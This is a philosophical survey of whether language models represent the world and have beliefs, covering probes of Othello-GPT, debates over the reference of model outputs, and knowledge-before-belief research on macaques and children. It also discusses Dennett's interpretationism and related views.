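On *informational* theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a separate small program trained to read some fact from a model's activations. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it about the board or the rules. Using probes, they could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

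A probe could succeed by working out the position itself from traces of the earlier moves. *Causal* theories therefore add that the state must affect what the system does. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that a probe would read a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the model was using the information. Later work suggests that it may choose moves by thousands of separate rules of thumb. That would make its use of the board less like ordinary reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the model has no representation of the board.

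On *structural* theories, the relations among a system's states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as on a map. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, examples pairing the names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. It could then match blue colours with their codes, which suggests that it had learned how colours are related. But a structure can fit more than one thing, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it may not determine which one a state refers to. The models in the H₂O world and the XYZ world have the same internal structure, so a purely structural theory could not distinguish them. Informational and causal theories can, because different liquids led to the text in the two worlds.

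*Teleological* theories appeal to what a state is for. A toad's visual system has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things because detecting them helped the toad's ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights much as evolution selects traits, even though training adjusts weights in a chosen direction and mutations are random. It is harder to say what training selects *for*. A model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, so perhaps its states have the function of tracking text rather than water. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could represent the world in order to predict text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe another answer, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that later training on people's preferences can give a model's states the function of carrying information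 about the world. That seems plausible where people reward answers for being true, but less so where they reward answers for sounding good.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they give several replies to the general worry. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. Representation also does not always require the thing represented to be a cause. A barometer represents a coming storm because the same drop in pressure affects the barometer and causes the storm. A capable enough reader could also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the text it receives, much as scientists infer things too small to see.

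These arguments make it reasonable to think that a model's internal states can be about things outside it, but they establish less about whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions, though they think language models meet them more fully. They consider the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

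### New names

A model's words might refer to things even if the model had no thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page of a biography that blows into a faulty photocopier. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy comes from something an author wrote. They call this *derivative* reference. A language model also writes sentences that nobody has written before, but they argue that these can inherit their meaning too. The words come from meaningful text, and the way the model combines them depends on that text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

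They then describe a case that this account can't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did as they asked, nobody had used it for him before, so there was no earlier use to inherit. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If the model has such intentions, they would explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

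The intention might instead belong to a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* But models without this training seem able to coin names too.
- *The model's makers.* But one team might build a model to hold conversations and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if new names referred in one case and not in the other.
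- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But a random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and they think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising suggestion, but it threatens to give meaning to too much. If a frog had evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet days, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be a word.

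Their reply about the user is doubtful, because they hold elsewhere that a sentence produced by picking words at random is meaningless as a whole, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. By that standard the random prompt isn't a request for anything, and it isn't obvious that a name coined in response refers to anyone. In an ordinary conversation, the user does ask for a new name for a real person, which may be enough to make the name refer.

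Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer at all, but they think the names provide some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This evidence is fairly weak because it depends on a judgement about reference that a sceptic needn't share. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp suggests an intermediate position, in which a model might have an object in mind in some more primitive way that doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

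### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, claim that even ordinary words don't refer to anything when a language model produces them. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't.

To support the first premise, they imagine that a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge her statement false. If so, although her listeners would naturally have taken "bat" to mean a cricket bat, it meant the animal because she intended it to. They argue that the point applies to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else in another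 language, and a speaker must somehow select one set of conventions.

The intentions they require are minimal. Sita's concept of the animal only has to lead her to use the word "bat". But they argue that a language model doesn't meet even this requirement, because it converts the word into the same list of numbers, or *vector*, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

This is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a model starts with one vector for each word or part of a word and then updates it, layer by layer, using the words that came before. The vector for "bat" will be different after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This removes a main reason for thinking that nothing in the model could play the part of Sita's two concepts, though it doesn't prove that the model has a concept of either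 kind of bat.

Others reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer because of its history in a community, whatever its user knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point of Saul Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to keep its reference. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of use in its training text.

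People learn a great deal from what chatbots write, which would be surprising if the text meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply a meaning themselves. If an ant's trail happened to spell out an English sentence, someone who came across it would read it as English, and when a source is useful, it can be worth continuing to pretend that its output is meaningful.

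They finish with an example much like the twin weights. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same output. They conclude that its output doesn't depend on whether its training text is intelligible.

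A content externalist will object that this argument proves too much, since Oscar would also have said the same things if "water" had meant XYZ, and nobody concludes that his words are meaningless. But the comparison isn't quite fair to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because XYZ looks just like water, whereas in English* the word "bat" might mean an umbrella. A child who grew up speaking English* would see umbrellas when people said "bat", so she would differ internally from a child who grew up speaking English. A model trained only on text would be the same internally in either case. With every word, it is in the position Putnam was in with "elm" and "beech", relying on other people to connect the word with things. Relying on others in this way doesn't make a word meaningless, since Putnam's "elm" still referred to elms, but unlike the model, he could have asked someone to show him an elm.

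Many current models learn from images as well as text. If the training photographs labelled "bat" showed umbrellas, such a model would have different weights, so it is closer to the child in this respect. The models in the H₂O world and the XYZ world would still have the same weights, because photographs of the two liquids look the same.

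## Which state people and other animals attribute first

Someone watching Nadia go upstairs could use either what she believes or what she knows to predict that she will open the drawer. Psychologists long assumed that observers begin with belief. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees can attribute states of mind to others, an ability called *theory of mind* or *mindreading*. Several philosophers replied that the best evidence would be an animal that attributes *false* beliefs. A chimpanzee could expect a rival to go where the food is just by thinking about the food, but to expect the rival to go where the food used to be, it must keep track of the rival's mind.

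False-belief tasks, like the one with the ball and the basket, became the standard test. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips and colleagues argue that psychologists have paid too much attention to these tasks, because attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. They look for four features that distinguish attributing knowledge.

1. It is factive. Observers attribute knowledge only of what they themselves take to be true.
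2. It requires more than true belief. Observers don't attribute knowledge to someone who is right by luck.
3. Observers can credit others with knowledge that they lack themselves.
4. It isn't tied to one sense, such as sight.

Apes seem to meet the third condition. In one experiment, a human competitor could see which of two containers held food, but the chimpanzees and bonobos could not. The apes preferred the container he reached for, as if he knew something they didn't.

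### Fruit that leaves its box and comes back

The second feature is harder to test, because people who have a true belief usually also have knowledge. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others’ ignorance?*, separated the two in a test of 144 free-ranging rhesus macaques at the Cayo Santiago field station. A man knelt behind a small stage with a box at each end and watched a plastic lemon slide into one of the boxes. He then raised a screen that hid the stage from him but not from the monkey.

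Half the monkeys saw the lemon slide out of the box and straight back in. The other half saw the box flip open and shut while the lemon stayed where it was. Both groups could see the lemon for about two seconds. The man then lowered the screen, reached into one of the boxes and kept still for ten seconds while a camera recorded how long the monkey looked. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise.

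A second experiment, with 199 monkeys and a plastic apple, reversed the directions in which the fruit and the boxes moved. In the first experiment, the lemon had moved towards the man and the box away from him, which might have made the monkeys notice his blocked view in only one condition.

| What moved while the man couldn't see | Experiment | Looking time, wrong box | Looking time, right box |
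|---|---|---|---|
| The box | First | 3.19 s | 2.32 s |
| The box | Second | 3.65 s | 2.36 s |
| The fruit | First | 3.54 s | 3.64 s |
| The fruit | Second | 3.63 s | 3.62 s |

When only the box had moved, the monkeys looked longer if the man reached into the wrong box, so they apparently expected him to choose the right one. When the fruit had moved, they looked equally long wherever he reached. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.32), but it was in the larger second one (p = 0.04).

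Williamson thinks the monkeys are sensitive to a Gettier case. Once the man has seen the fruit go into the box, they treat him as knowing where it is, and by default they assume that he continues to know. He loses this knowledge when the fruit comes out, because it is no longer in the box. He doesn't regain it when the fruit goes back in, because he doesn't see it return, although his belief is true again and still justified. If the monkeys had been tracking his belief, they would have expected him to choose the right box in both conditions, because his belief never changed.

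Horschler and colleagues, more modestly, think that monkeys form *awareness relations*, which link an agent to a piece of true information and are either on or off. If the fruit moves while the agent can't see it, the link switches off and the monkey makes no prediction. This also fits an earlier finding that chimpanzees treated a competitor as uninformed when an experimenter had lifted the food and put it back in the same place while the competitor wasn't looking. Horschler and colleagues deny that the monkeys attribute knowledge or ignorance, because they think the agent still knows where the fruit is once it is back in its original place. A monkey that attributed knowledge to the agent would therefore have expected him to find it.

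The two sides disagree partly about whether the man still knows where the lemon is. Suppose Nadia's husband takes her passport out of the drawer, checks the expiry date and puts it back. Many people would say that she knew where it was throughout, or at least knows now. If that is right, the monkeys are using a cruder rule than people do, and "awareness" is the better word for what they attribute. Williamson could answer that Nadia's husband was likely to put the passport back, whereas the lemon could just as easily have ended up in the other box. Repeating the experiment with the fruit on a spring, so that it was bound to return, would help to decide between the two views.

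The looking times also don't show whether monkeys attribute ignorance or no state at all. A man who doesn't know which of two boxes holds the fruit might reach into either, so a monkey that took him to be ignorant would have no expectation about where he would reach, just like a monkey that attributed no state to him. If monkeys expected an ignorant person to look for information before reaching, that would be stronger evidence that they attribute ignorance.

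The result counts against the idea that monkeys simply attribute true beliefs. But after the fruit had moved, the monkeys looked for over 3.5 seconds even when the man chose the right box. Fruit that moves by itself may have interested them enough to mask an expectation they had.

### Children

By six months, infants take some account of what other people have seen. If someone repeatedly reaches for one of two objects, infants expect her to prefer it, but not if she couldn't see the other one. At three, most children can say who knows what is in a closed container, but they don't pass spoken false-belief tasks until four or later. Phillips and colleagues report the same order among deaf children, autistic children and children in several non-Western cultures.

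Whether infants can also attribute beliefs is unclear. Some experiments suggested that they can by 15 months, but several attempts to replicate those results have failed. The evidence about great apes is mixed too, since a few studies suggest that apes anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. The claim that other primates attribute knowledge but not belief is therefore much better supported for monkeys than for apes.

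In a children's version of the monkeys' test, Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, and then puts it back in the red one. Many children between four and six fail to predict that Maxi will look in the red cupboard. Phillips and colleagues take this as evidence that they can't yet attribute a true belief that falls short of knowledge.

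The problem with that interpretation is that children of this age usually pass false-belief tasks. A child who can work out where Maxi would look if he were wrong should also be able to work out where he would look if he were right. Nazlı Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy suggested in 2017 that the answer is so obvious that children suspect a trick. They found that children did well when the story also included somebody with a false belief, which made the question more sensible. Phillips and colleagues cite the same study for a different conclusion, that children succeed once the story is no longer a Gettier case.

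*Knowledge First, Belief Later?* describes a newer experiment in which the knowledge and belief tasks were equally demanding. Fifty children aged four and five had to attribute knowledge that they lacked themselves and revise their answers about what they and others knew. They did well, so the early success with knowledge isn't just a result of easier tests. But the children who were better at attributing false beliefs tended to be worse at attributing knowledge, perhaps because they were applying a new skill too widely.

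### How quickly adults judge

If people worked out what someone knows by first working out what she believes, judgements about knowledge should take longer than judgements about belief. *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief* (Phillips, Knobe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this with 701 adults in two rounds. In one story, Mira is looking at Neptune through her telescope. In different versions, she found it using a reliable book, pointed the telescope at some bright dots without consulting the book, or misread the book and is looking for Mercury. Participants judged as quickly as they could whether "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" was true. In other trials, the sentence had "thinks" instead of "knows".

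Correct answers took 2,508 milliseconds on average for "knows" and 2,587 for "thinks". There was no reliable difference in the version where the character had a different belief, as when Mira is looking for Mercury. In the version where the character was right, "thinks" may have slowed people down because it sounds odd to say that someone *thinks* something she plainly knows. Another 537 participants rated how odd the sentences sounded, and their ratings could explain the gap in that version.

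The ratings couldn't explain the gap when the character was ignorant, where correct answers took 2,461 milliseconds for "knows" and 2,641 for "thinks". But the correct answer there was "false" for both sentences, and denying knowledge should be quicker than denying belief. Mira hasn't looked at her book, which is enough to show that she doesn't know she is looking at Neptune, but to show that she doesn't think so, we also have to rule out a hunch. Even someone who defines knowledge as justified true belief can deny that Mira knows without considering what she believes. So the experiment is good evidence that people don't always check belief first, but weaker evidence about how they *credit* someone with knowledge.

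The result also holds in French. French speakers use *penser que* ("think that") about one and a half times as often as *savoir que* ("know that"), yet 150 French participants were faster to judge knowledge than belief. According to *Knowledge without belief*, autistic participants show the same pattern, and a brain response that occurs when people judge beliefs is absent when they make similar judgements about knowledge.

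### Is it really knowledge that comes first?

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept that something like knowledge comes first but doubt that it is knowledge in the adult sense. Suppose Eve sees Clark Kent go into a house. She knows that Clark Kent is there, but she knows that *Superman* is there only if she knows that they are the same man. Adults take this into account when they attribute knowledge. Young children seem to keep track only of who has seen what, and they begin to understand cases like Eve's at about four, when they also begin to pass false-belief tasks. On this view, basic knowledge attribution comes before belief attribution, and the adult kind develops alongside it.

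Rakoczy and Proft predicted that adults would no longer attribute knowledge faster than belief in cases like Eve's, where they can't rely on the basic kind of knowledge attribution. *Is knowledge ascription primary relative to belief ascription?* reports three studies, with about 5,000 participants in total, in which adults were still faster to attribute knowledge in these cases. The prediction about adults therefore failed, but the developmental claim could still be true, since an adult may be quick at something she learned at age four.

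Animals may also have several separate abilities for detecting what others know. Ring-tailed lemurs take advantage of what others can see but not of what others can hear, whereas rhesus macaques do both. Foster (2026), in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Mindreading*, infers that different species detect different kinds of knowledge, and that only humans attribute a wide range of them. If so, not all early mindreaders share the fourth feature on the list.

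*Evidence for Distinct Factive and Non-Factive Mentalization Systems in Adults and Infants* (Kispál and Kovacs, 2025) used eye tracking to measure how quickly 32 adults and 24 infants aged 19 months looked at a ball when it reappeared. Participants were slower when they had to switch from attributing a belief to attributing knowledge or ignorance than when they switched from one belief to another. This supports the idea of two systems, but it also suggests that infants can attribute beliefs well before they are four.

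Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, agrees that knowledge comes first but argues that most of the listed features don't separate it from true belief. You can have a true belief that I lack, and beliefs aren't tied to one sense either. She thinks it is enough to call knowledge a factive state of mind, meaning one that necessarily has only truths as its content. Relaxing that condition gives us belief, which is harder to detect because more kinds of circumstance can produce it. She also keeps the view that whoever knows something believes it, and treats survey answers to the contrary as mistakes.

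In *Actual Knowledge*, their reply to critics, Phillips and colleagues object that monkeys surely don't think about what is necessarily true. This objection seems to miss Nagel's point. A monkey can keep track of a state that necessarily involves truth without thinking about necessity, just as it can find water without thinking that water is necessarily H₂O.

In *Knowledge is belief*, Bender and Gatewood reject the sharp contrast between knowing and believing and place both on a scale of certainty. They argue that we have taken most of what we say we know on trust, such as that the Earth is round. But trusting someone who knows is an ordinary way of coming to know, and people can be completely certain of falsehoods.

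In up to a quarter of the world's languages, speakers must indicate grammatically whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from others, so English and French are a narrow basis for claims about all human beings. In Peru, children who speak Junín Quechua, which has such markers, understand the difference between appearance and reality well before they pass false-belief tasks. This is a good reason to study more languages, but it isn't evidence against the proposal that people attribute knowledge before belief, since these children also find false beliefs hard.

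### One map of a shared world

Williamson thinks there is a good reason for mindreaders to attribute knowledge first. Every animal needs something like a map of its surroundings. A mindreader who also kept a separate map for each companion's view of those surroundings, and another for each companion's view of *her* view, would soon run out of capacity. Keeping one map and marking the other knowers on it takes much less capacity. The map then shows, for example, who can see the fruit and whose view a bush is blocking. By default, she treats whatever is on the map as known to everyone, and she does extra work only when someone has missed something. Williamson, following Robert Gordon, calls this default the *shared world*.

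The default may also explain how people coordinate. After a loudspeaker announcement, everyone seems to know what was said, to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody could work through all those steps, but people who assume that everyone knows whatever is true can apply the same assumption to the fact that everyone knows what was said. They will then act as if they had worked through every step.

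Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) provide some support for the claim that tracking knowledge takes less computing power than tracking belief. They used an optimisation process to find the best way to predict another agent's behaviour at different levels of computing power. With little power, the best strategy was to track what the other agent knew, and it led to mistakes in the same situations in which monkeys, young children and distracted adults make them. With more power, the best strategy was to represent the other agent's beliefs. So knowledge may come first because it is an approximation that needs little computing power, which is not quite the conclusion a knowledge-first philosopher would want.

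In *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, Pierre Jacob raises two difficulties for the comparison with maps. Suppose Anne knows that there is a banana in a box and Sally doesn't. Anne could make a second map, for Sally, that leaves out the banana, but she would still have to represent that this map is *Sally's*, which neither map shows. Anne could instead mark Sally on her own map, but the mark would still have to stand for a relation between Sally and the banana.

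Jacob also objects that Anne can't predict what Sally will do without some idea of what Sally wants, and wanting isn't factive. Likewise, the macaques could have expected the man to reach for the lemon only if they took him to want it. So even if people and other animals attribute knowledge before belief, attributing knowledge alone isn't enough to predict action.

What observers attribute first is not necessarily what causes the behaviour. A pedestrian uses the red light to predict that cars will stop, because the colour of the light is much easier to see than anything in a driver's head. The red light does help to make drivers stop, but only through their beliefs about its colour, and a driver who mistakes green for red will also stop.

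Williamson accepts that the order of attribution doesn't by itself settle which states a scientific theory should treat as basic, but he thinks it favours knowledge. The shared-world default is efficient for almost any thinker with limited resources, so it isn't an accident of human evolution. He also argues that rival theories tend to rely implicitly on knowledge. A theorist who says that people revise their credences when they *learn* something is already assuming that they come to know it.

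This argument provides only limited evidence about what causes action. Attributing knowledge by default would be useless if knowledge weren't a fairly reliable guide to what people do, so the argument helps to explain why someone who sees that the burglar knows about the diamond can expect a long search. But the effort saved is the observer's, and it plays no part in causing the search. Phillips and colleagues think that knowledge attribution evolved mainly for learning from others, because it predicts poorly what people will do when they are mistaken or right by luck. If so, its early appearance is even weaker evidence about what causes action.

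A man who has seen a lemon go into the left-hand box, and has seen nothing since, will look for it there, even if the lemon has been out of the box in the meantime. But the macaques expected him to look there only when the lemon had stayed in the box.

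## How interpretation assigns states of mind

To predict where a man will reach, an observer has to interpret him, using some idea of what he has had a chance to learn and what he wants. *Interpretationists* think that having a belief consists in behaving in ways that the best rational interpretation would explain by that belief. If they are right, the rules of good interpretation determine which systems have states of mind, so it matters whether those rules start from belief or from knowledge.

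### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use what we know about its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. We have to return to the physical stance when that assumption fails, as it would if someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium.

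The *intentional stance* has the following steps.

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.
5. If it turns out to be less than perfectly rational, revise the assumptions downwards.

In the second step, Dennett's rule credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they don't normally form a belief about it because it doesn't matter to them. A false belief needs a special history, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar,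 that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guessed that his rule covers more than 90 per cent of anyone's beliefs, though he doubted that anybody could count them.

The basic desires are for things like survival, food and comfort, and most other desires are for whatever the system believes will help it get these. The resulting predictions are often rough. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones. Using the stance, we can predict that she will play one of these, but not which one.

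### Real patterns

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that Martians who could predict everything we do from the motions of particles would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. This suggests that we are believers only from the point of view of observers with limited powers of calculation.

Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who saw only particles wouldn't notice what these ways have in common. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and buying wine on the way. He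 predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. To make the same prediction, the Martian would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the route, and the human's success would look like magic to him.

In a later article, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For example, 900 dots might form alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, except for nine dots of the wrong colour. "Alternating blocks of ten, except for these nine dots" is much shorter than a list of 900 colours. Beliefs and desires likewise give a short description of what a person does, with exceptions for lapses of memory and passing whims. Dennett held that if two such descriptions are equally good, each with its own exceptions, there is no fact about which beliefs the person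 really has. This may happen when people deceive themselves.

Dennett held that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter, so he didn't regard beliefs as a useful fiction. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find it "too interpretivist" to say that whatever we can usefully predict as an agent is by definition an agent. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as one. Someone who follows List's approach can treat successful prediction as evidence of belief and still accept that facts about the system's internal workings could outweigh it. For Dennett, nothing could outweigh it, because having beliefs is being predictable in this way.

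Others treat a language model's beliefs as a fiction, like those of a character in a play. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally requires somebody to play the role, and an actor playing Hamlet has beliefs of his own. This objection works well against the comparison with acting, but less well against a comparison with novels, where only the author has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the fictional view altogether. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands our questions, and argue that a system that does this must also have beliefs and desires.

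### What else belief might require

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare interpretationism with its main rivals. Their chief example is a *language agent*, a program that plans with a language model and stores its observations and goals as sentences in a file. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do at the party.

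| Theory | What a believer needs | Does the party planner have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Behaviour best explained by beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and reason as if something were so | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, plus dispositions to have certain experiences | A borderline case, if it can't have experiences |
| Representationalism | Stored representations with the right role | Yes, if the sentences in its file play that role |
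| Views that require consciousness | Conscious experience | Only if it is conscious |

Schwitzgebel defends wide dispositionalism, on which someone who believes her passport is in the drawer will tend to feel surprised if the drawer is empty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experience. They think we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. Shevlin similarly calls belief a "shallow" concept, because it applies to systems largely regardless of how they work inside.

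Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) gives a reason to think that a system's internal workings matter to whether it has a mind. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type during an hour's conversation and looks each one up. It would converse like a person, but it seems to have no thoughts about what it is discussing. Dennett can answer that such a machine could not be built, because there are far too many possible conversations for any physical machine to store. But if it did exist, its behaviour would still be as easy to interpret as ours.

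A famous argument about neural networks instead casts doubt on whether human beings have beliefs. William Ramsey (not the Frank Ramsey who measured credences), Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made it in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990). According to them, everyday psychology implies that each belief is a separate state with a content, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. Suppose a detective believes that a village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train isn't running. The butler says he stayed at the hotel and took that train. Either belief could lead the detective to conclude that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did.

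Ramsey, Stich and Garon then described a small network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to judge sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. It answered correctly, but no single part of it stored the information about dogs' fur, because every weight helped to store every sentence. When they trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, its weights were different throughout. In such a network it makes no sense to ask which stored belief led to an answer. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, people have no beliefs.

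Nine years earlier, Dennett had distinguished the two claims that this argument conflates. The first is that people's behaviour has a real pattern, which he thought nobody could seriously doubt. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, with a separate inner state for each belief. He expected some version of the second claim to prove true, mainly because he couldn't think of another way for a brain to manage so much information. If neural networks provide another way, an interpretationist can give up the second claim and keep the first. The argument threatens representationalists because they can't do this.

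It still raises a difficulty for interpretationism. Davidson's argument that reasons are causes depended on the difference between having a reason and acting on it, and the question of which belief the detective acted on is of the same kind. An interpretationist can answer by asking what the detective would have concluded if someone had told him that the hotel was open. If he would still have suspected the butler, and would also have done so if he had learned only that the train was running, this test doesn't show which belief he acted on. The interpretationist may then have to say that there is nothing more to find out.

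Experiments on a later network, Othello-GPT, also make the premise less secure, because they suggest that a network can keep some pieces of information separate while it is running. But the 1990 argument was about what a network stores in its weights, and information that is separate in the activations could still be thoroughly mixed in the weights.

### The thermostat objection

We might say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. If being predictable in this way is sufficient for belief, thermostats have beliefs, which many people consider absurd. Dennett himself pointed out that we can even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and thinks it is already there.

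The lectern is easy to exclude, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its belief and desire to fit. For the thermostat, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from William Child. Under *pure interpretationism*, anything we can interpret as having beliefs has them, while *supplemented interpretationism* adds a further condition. They take Dennett to require that the interpretation explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this condition because an engineer can explain everything it does by the way a metal strip bends.

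But if one explanation is better only because it is easier for us, then the Martians' superior abilities would again cast doubt on whether we have beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a condition that doesn't depend on the observer's abilities. An explanation by thoughts and wants is justified when it groups behaviour that no single lower-level explanation covers. Nadia might look for her passport by opening a drawer, ringing her husband or sending her son upstairs, and nothing in the chemistry of her muscles unites these actions. By contrast, the same simple mechanism is involved in everything the thermostat does to keep the room warm.

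This condition also helps answer the common complaint that a language model is "just" predicting the next word. Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a van Gogh is just plant pigment in oil, which leaves out why anyone values it. Next-word prediction also can't explain why a model told one traveller to take the bus and another to take the train, because the model predicts the next word whatever it writes. To show that its apparent beliefs are redundant, a critic would need to find a single mechanism that covers all the cases where it acts as if the train were cancelled, and no others.

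In *True Believers*, Dennett was more willing to grant thermostats a few belief-like states with very little content. The same control could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that *something* is too low. If we gave it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear their complaints and enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, it would be much harder to use for anything but heating, and its beliefs would more clearly be about heat. Dennett saw no point in this series of additions at which real belief begins. This gradual view fits the rest of his theory better than a sharp condition does, and it makes the objection less serious, since crediting a thermostat with a trace of belief claims little.

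### Should interpretation maximise truth or knowledge?

Dennett's rule mostly assigns true beliefs. Davidson had defended a similar idea about language. He imagined an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language, who has only their behaviour as evidence. She needs to know what they believe to work out what their sentences mean, and vice versa. She can solve both problems together by following the *principle of charity*, which is to assign meanings that make the speakers right as often as is plausible. Davidson thought that this principle partly determines what speakers mean, and is not merely a way of finding out.

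Williamson proposed in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that interpretation should maximise knowledge instead. In *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (2012), McGlynn examines Williamson's main example. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He sees a stranger, Celia, in front of him and makes many guesses about her character and past. The guesses are all false of Celia but, by coincidence, all true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

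Suppose Emanuel makes 12 judgements. He can see that two of them are true of Celia: she is standing in front of him, and she is wearing a green coat. The other ten are guesses, such as that she grew up by the sea. Elsie is miles away, wearing a red coat.

| If "she" refers to | True judgements | Judgements that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Celia | 2 | 2 |
| Elsie | 10 | 0 |

If the rule is to maximise true belief, "she" refers to Elsie, which is plainly wrong, since Emanuel has no thoughts about her. If the rule is to maximise knowledge, "she" refers to Celia, because Emanuel knows two things about her. His guesses wouldn't be knowledge even if they were about Elsie, because they would be true by luck.

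Williamson suggests that the causal connections that matter for reference are, roughly, the ones through which a person can gain knowledge of a thing. Celia's role in causing Emanuel's judgements isn't enough to explain why "she" refers to her, because the optician who made his glasses also helped to cause them, and Emanuel isn't thinking about the optician.

The example is less damaging to Davidson than it first appears. *Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge* points out that if we settle what Emanuel believes before we interpret his words, maximising the true beliefs he expresses also favours Celia, because he has no beliefs about Elsie to express. The two rules give different answers here only if we have to work out his beliefs and his meanings together, as Davidson wanted. McGlynn mentions another possible defence, that an interpreter should look for a general rule for the word "she"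 before assigning it a referent on one occasion. A rule such as "the woman the speaker is looking at" would make most speakers right most of the time and would also give the correct answer for Emanuel.

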